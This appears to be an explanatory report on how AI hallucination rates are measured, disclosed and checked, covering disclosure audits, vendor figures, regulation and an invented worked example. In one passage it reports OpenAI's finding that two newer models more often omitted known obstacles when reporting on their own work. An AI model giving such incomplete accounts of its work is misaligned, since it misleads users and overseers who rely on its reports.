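The criterion on model versions would catch the common shortcut of using one version's results for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra parallel computation. OpenAI discloses this and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. The difference could easily matter for a hallucination rate, because a system that compares several attempts at an answer may decline to answer more often.

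Two parts of STREAM should not carry over to hallucination rates. A weapons test is meant to find the most a model can do, so McCaslin and colleagues want testers to use the best prompts, tools and sampling methods available, and to report maximum scores as well as averages. A hallucination rate should describe the system as people use it. If a tester draws five answers to each question and keeps the best, the reported rate will be lower than the rate users encounter in a product that gives one answer.

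### How much do published papers disclose?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, after examining two scores for nominally the same model on the same coding test. The scores differed by about ten points, and the reports didn't contain enough information to explain why.

The title is slightly misleading because only eight of the twelve papers introduce tests of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The other four introduce older tests such as HumanEval and MMLU. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five fields, and its score is the average of the fields that apply.

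| Field | Eight agent papers | Four older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the test (version, subset, grader) | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Software around the model | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper reported what its runs cost. None gave a checksum for the software environment either, and several gave only a movable tag.

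The averages are less reliable than the zeros because a single auditor scored each paper once, and the scoring is sometimes inconsistent. MBPP, one of the older tests, got full marks for cost because its paper reports the computation used in training, but the SWE-bench paper reports this too and got zero. The SWE-bench paper also got only half marks for settings, although it states its sampling method and the number of attempts per task, which is all the published scoring rules require for full marks.

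In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, the field for surrounding software scores 0.44 and raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it. They also suggest that this field lowers the average, which contradicts their table.

The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about the hallucination figures that developers publish. Its most useful finding is that every zero came from an omission, and the auditor found no paper that misstated how it ran its tests. If people omit facts because nothing prompts them to write the facts down, software can solve much of the problem.

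### A shared format for results

Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore propose a manifest, a small file in a standard format that the testing software writes at the end of every run. They supply patches of about 30 lines each that add this step to two existing agent programs. They also supply a script that checks whether a manifest has the required fields. The script doesn't check whether the values are plausible, so it would accept a temperature of 999.

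| Fact | STREAM | Manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | Minimum | Yes |
| Exact version of the test | Name, and any changes to the method | Yes |
| Model | Minimum | Name used and provider |
| Refusals | Where they affect the result | Count |
| Grader's agreement with people | Full credit | No |
| Confidence interval | Minimum | No |
| Number of runs or attempts | Full credit | Yes |
| Run date | No | Yes |
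| Snapshot of the documents searched | No | No |
| Expiry conditions | No | No |

STREAM is stronger on statistics and graders, and the manifest is stronger on identifying the run. A tester who followed both would still have to report the retrieval corpus and the expiry conditions.

The manifest also has a field for the inference engine, the software that runs a model's weights. STREAM doesn't list the engine by name. A survey by Pape and colleagues, cited in Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), found 9,018 papers whose researchers had run language models on their own machines. Of those with no published code, only about 36% named the engine. The survey also found that switching between five engines changed one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths test by up to 16.6 points.

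Verma would add the token limit, the actual response lengths, the share of responses that hit the limit, and the stopping rules. In one of the book's experiments, raising the limit from 8 tokens to 1,024 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths problems from 0.08% to 93.18%. Even at 256 tokens, a more realistic limit for a hallucination test, 59.2% of the responses were incomplete, and a grader may label such responses as abstentions.

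### Three recent figures

OpenAI's current hallucination rate is hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on hallucinations out of more than 70, with a single subsection on cases that users flagged. A newer card covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A review by the blogger thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. Such an omission can mislead a user without increasing a hallucination count based on false statements.

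Flagged cases help find faults, but they have the selection problem described earlier. In this case, the problem favours a new model over the one whose errors users flagged.

Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations flagged for factual errors.

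*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of questions correctly on a test called 100Q-Hard and was unsure on 12.9%. The guide describes the 60.1% score as nearly double Claude Opus 4.6's 41%, but it is only about one and a half times as high.

The third figure is the 4% hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience v1.1. The table shows which facts come with each figure or can be inferred from it. A dash marks a fact that a reader must look for elsewhere, perhaps in the developer's documents.

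| | GPT-5.5 Instant | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Claim | Answer | Answer |
| Correct | – | 60.1% | Below 50% |
| Declined | – | 12.9% | – |
| Overall error rate | – | 27.0% | 2% to 4% |
| Error rate when answering | – | 31% | Needs exact accuracy |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | – | 68% | 4% |
| Number of questions | – | 100, judging by the name | 3,000 |
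| Number of runs | – | – | One |
| Grader | – | – | Named model |
| Tester | Developer | Developer | Outside company |

The 52.5% is a relative reduction, not a hallucination rate. It could describe a drop from 20% to 9.5%, which would mean about one claim in ten went from false to correct, or a drop from 1% to 0.475%, which would affect about one claim in 190. Either is possible in principle. OpenAI has published rates of 1% or less for GPT-5-thinking with web browsing on three sets of prompts, and much higher rates for other models and tests.

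The Anthropic figures provide far more information. If every answer is correct, wrong or unsure, readers can calculate the share of wrong answers by subtraction. They can also calculate a score at any penalty L, such as 0.33 per question at L = 1 and −0.21 at L = 3. If the test has 100 questions, the decimals suggest that the figures are averages over several runs, since a single run could produce only whole percentages. With 100 questions, a 27% error rate from one run would have an interval of about 19% to 36%.

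Artificial Analysis publishes the most complete record of the three, although its headline number still needs the accuracy figure beside it.

### When the law requires an explanation

Texas has already taken action over a hallucination rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals AI tools for writing clinical documentation. Healthcare Dive reported that the company had advertised rates below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000, which is the same number, for "severe" ones.

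A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300,000 outputs with no such errors to put the rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Checking them at two minutes each would take a person 10,000 hours. Automated grading would not easily solve this, because a grader that wrongly flagged only one sound output in 1,000 would give a rate a hundred times too high.

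Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an agreement with Pieces on 18 September 2024 (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). Paxton called the company's advertised metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It also stressed that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, not a financial settlement.

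If Pieces advertises a metric for its AI products, the assurance requires the company to explain what the metric means and how it calculated it. Those explanations would resolve most of the confusion over denominators. But the assurance binds only Pieces, and no court ruled on whether the company's figures were accurate.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader duty, requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy level and the relevant accuracy metrics. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring, but usually not ordinary chatbots. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

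The article doesn't prescribe a hallucination rate or a denominator. A provider might satisfy it by declaring only the share of correct answers, leaving the buyer unable to tell whether the other responses were errors or refusals.

### A complete report on an invented system

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A housing association has an assistant that answers tenants' questions from its policy documents. The association tests it on 600 questions, five about each of 120 documents. The assistant can search 100 of those documents. The other 20 are for staff only, so it should decline the 100 questions about them.

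| | All questions | Answer in the index | Answer not in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Declined | 116 | 26 | 90 |
| Total | 600 | 500 | 100 |

The association counts a partly correct answer as an attempt but not as an error.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 24 / 600 | 4.0% | 2.7% to 5.9% |
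| Error rate when answering | 24 / 484 | 5.0% | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | 24 / 150 | 16.0% | 11.0% to 22.7% |

If results on the same document have a correlation of 0.1, the interval for the overall error rate widens to 2.5% to 6.3%.

The score per question is 0.75 at L = 0, 0.71 at L = 1, 0.63 at L = 3 and 0.39 at L = 9. The highest possible score is 0.83, since 100 questions have no answer in the index. Before the run, the association chose the score at L = 3 as its headline figure, because wrong advice about a tenancy does more harm than a referral to the office.

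In a second run, the association told the assistant to answer the 116 questions it had declined. It got 11 right and 105 wrong, so declining had lost about one correct answer for every ten errors avoided.

Rent accounts for a quarter of the questions but half of the 24 errors. The error rate is 8% on rent (12 of 150), 2.5% on repairs (5 of 200), 2.7% on tenancy rules (4 of 150) and 3% on complaints (3 of 100).

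| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suite | Tenancy-600, version 1.2, in English |
| Question writers | Two housing officers, who kept or dropped no question because of a model's answer |
| Source corpus | 120 documents dated March 2019 to October 2026; officers checked all reference answers on 2 November 2026 |
| Retrieval corpus | 4,200 documents, snapshot of 6 November 2026, checksum attached |
| Model | Full name of a dated snapshot, with the host's name |
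| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, temperature 0.2, limit of 2,000 tokens |
| Tools | Document search that returns five passages; no web access |
| Prompt | Version 14, full text attached; it tells the model to decline if the passages lack the answer, and mentions no penalty |
| Incomplete responses | None empty or cut off |
| Grader | Dated snapshot of another developer's model, prompt attached |
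| Grader's accuracy | On 250 answers labelled by people, caught 46 of 50 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 200 sound ones |
| Runs | One, on 9 and 10 November 2026, after a pilot on 50 other questions |
| Registration | Plan sent to the tenants' panel on 4 November, with the headline penalty and a tolerance of 2 percentage points for re-tests |
| Logs | All responses, retrieved passages and grades, kept for two years |
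| Expiry | Any change of model or prompt, or a failed re-test; otherwise 9 February 2027. Index changes trigger a search comparison |

A reader who knows the grader's accuracy can correct the error rate among answered questions, which lowers it from 5.0% to about 4.4%. The corrected rate has an interval of 1.8% to 6.9%, not adjusted for clustering.

The record is about a page and a half long, and most of it can stay the same between tests. A tenant needs only the short version: "In November 2026 the assistant answered 450 of 600 test questions correctly, 10 partly and 24 wrongly, and declined to answer 116. Check anything it tells you about rent."

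### What lapses when the documents change

On 1 December the association adds 40 documents to the index, including a new rent policy and one of the 20 staff documents, which it has decided to publish. It then runs only the search step on the old and new indexes. The assistant would receive the same five passages in the same order for 552 questions, but not for the other 48.

| Part of the report | After the change |
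|---|---|
| Responses to the 552 unaffected questions | Still valid |
| Responses to the other 48 | Lapse; the association reruns these questions |
| Reference answers | Officers update those that the new documents change |
| Questions with an answer in the index | Rise from 500 to 505 |
| Rates, intervals and scores | Lapse until recalculated |
| Second run on declined questions | Lapses for any of the 48 |
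| Name, size and checksum of the index | Replaced |
| Model, prompt, settings and grader | Unchanged |
| Expiry date | Still 9 February 2027 |

The expiry date stays the same because most of the responses are still from November. If adding documents reset the date, a company could add a few each month and keep renewing a figure without ever retesting most of the suite.

In November, the assistant answered 38 of the 48 affected questions correctly, 1 partly correctly and 3 wrongly, and declined 6. In December, it answered 33 correctly, 1 partly correctly and 9 wrongly, and declined 5. Its totals for the whole suite are now 445 correct, 10 partly correct, 30 wrong and 115 declined, which gives an overall error rate of 5.0% and a score of 0.59 at L = 3.

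Seven answers have become wrong and one is no longer wrong. The error rate has risen by 1 percentage point, with an approximate interval of 0.1 to 1.9 points, so it is just inside the registered tolerance. But six of the seven new errors concern the rent policy, so the interval is too narrow. The association should remove the old policy from the index and rerun the affected questions before it renews the figure.

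A new model would have invalidated far more of the report. All 600 responses would have expired, and only the suite, the reference answers, the document records and the grading method would still have been usable. The grader's accuracy would also need to be checked again on the new model's answers.

### Burden and secrecy

An obvious objection to a record like this is the amount of work it takes. A three-person company may have nobody who can calculate a clustered interval, and labelling 250 answers at two minutes each takes more than eight hours. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM with this in mind. They wrote sample entries, found that many criteria took only a few sentences, and provide a three-page template. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from the people who wrote the standard and doesn't measure how long a company would take.

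Two tiers of reporting would answer most of the complaint. The first tier should apply to every published rate and include the four counts, the name of the suite, the model's exact version, any documents or search tool it was given, the grader and the run date. A small team has all of these by the end of a test, and the software can write most of them to a manifest. If the team can't calculate the interval, a reader can do so from the counts. The second tier would add the grader's measured accuracy, the second run on declined questions and outside checks. It suits companies that advertise a rate or sell to hospitals, law firms and public bodies.

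Secrecy is harder to settle because the standards disagree. Norman and colleagues want the questions published, but published questions can end up in training data. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold a sensitive detail if an independent body receives it and provides a statement for the report. They had weapons information in mind, but the same arrangement would work for a private test set.

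A tester can also publish a sample of the questions and a checksum of the full set before the run. The checksum reveals nothing about the questions, but once the tester retires and releases the suite, anyone can use it to confirm that these are the questions used in the test. STREAM already calls for at least one sample question, with a note on whether it is typical.

### Selective results and records nobody can check

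A complete record of one run can still mislead if the tester made twenty runs and published the best. Norman and colleagues describe a 2015 case in which a research team claimed a 10.2% relative improvement on a competition's previous best result. The team had submitted 200 different models to the scoring system, more than all other entrants combined.

Chance alone can produce a large apparent gain this way. Suppose a system has a 4% chance of error on each of 500 questions, independently in every run. A single run would average 20 errors (4.0%), the best of five runs about 15 (3.0%), and the best of 200 about 9 (1.8%). Real models repeat many of their errors across runs, so the spurious gain would be smaller.

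Registering the plan before the run makes selective reporting harder. The tester sends the suite, the build, the number of runs and the headline measure to an outside body, then reports every run in the plan. STREAM gives full credit for saying whether the developer registered its interpretation of the results in advance, so a developer can get the credit by admitting that it didn't. Registration also can't stop anyone from testing in private first and registering only a version that did well. The record should therefore list earlier runs on the same suite, though readers have to trust that list unless somebody can inspect the logs.

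A report should also record later edits. The web version of OpenAI's Astra card has a dated change log, and its 9 September entries describe revisions to the alignment section. A change log is easy to keep, and one would have helped readers of the Astra announcement, whose benchmark figures changed the day after publication.

The hardest objection is that a dishonest tester can fill in every field. Retained logs help, especially if the tester publishes a checksum of them with the result, because any later change to a response would change the checksum. But a checksum can't show that the responses came from the named model, which only someone with access to the system can establish.

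An outside re-run doesn't have to cover the whole suite. Suppose a company reports an overall error rate of 4%, and an outside tester asks the same build 200 similar questions. If the rate really is 4%, the chance of 14 or more errors is about 3%, so a count that high would be good reason to doubt the report. With that threshold, the re-run would catch a true rate of 8% about three times in four, but it would usually miss a true rate of 5%.

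Outsiders can do this for any model they can reach through an API, as long as the provider still offers the same snapshot. They need an invitation to do it for private systems. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its work from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site environment, rules on conflicts of interest and a process for settling disputes. Its stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors with that access could also draw a random sample of hallucination logs and rerun the questions, which would probably take them days.
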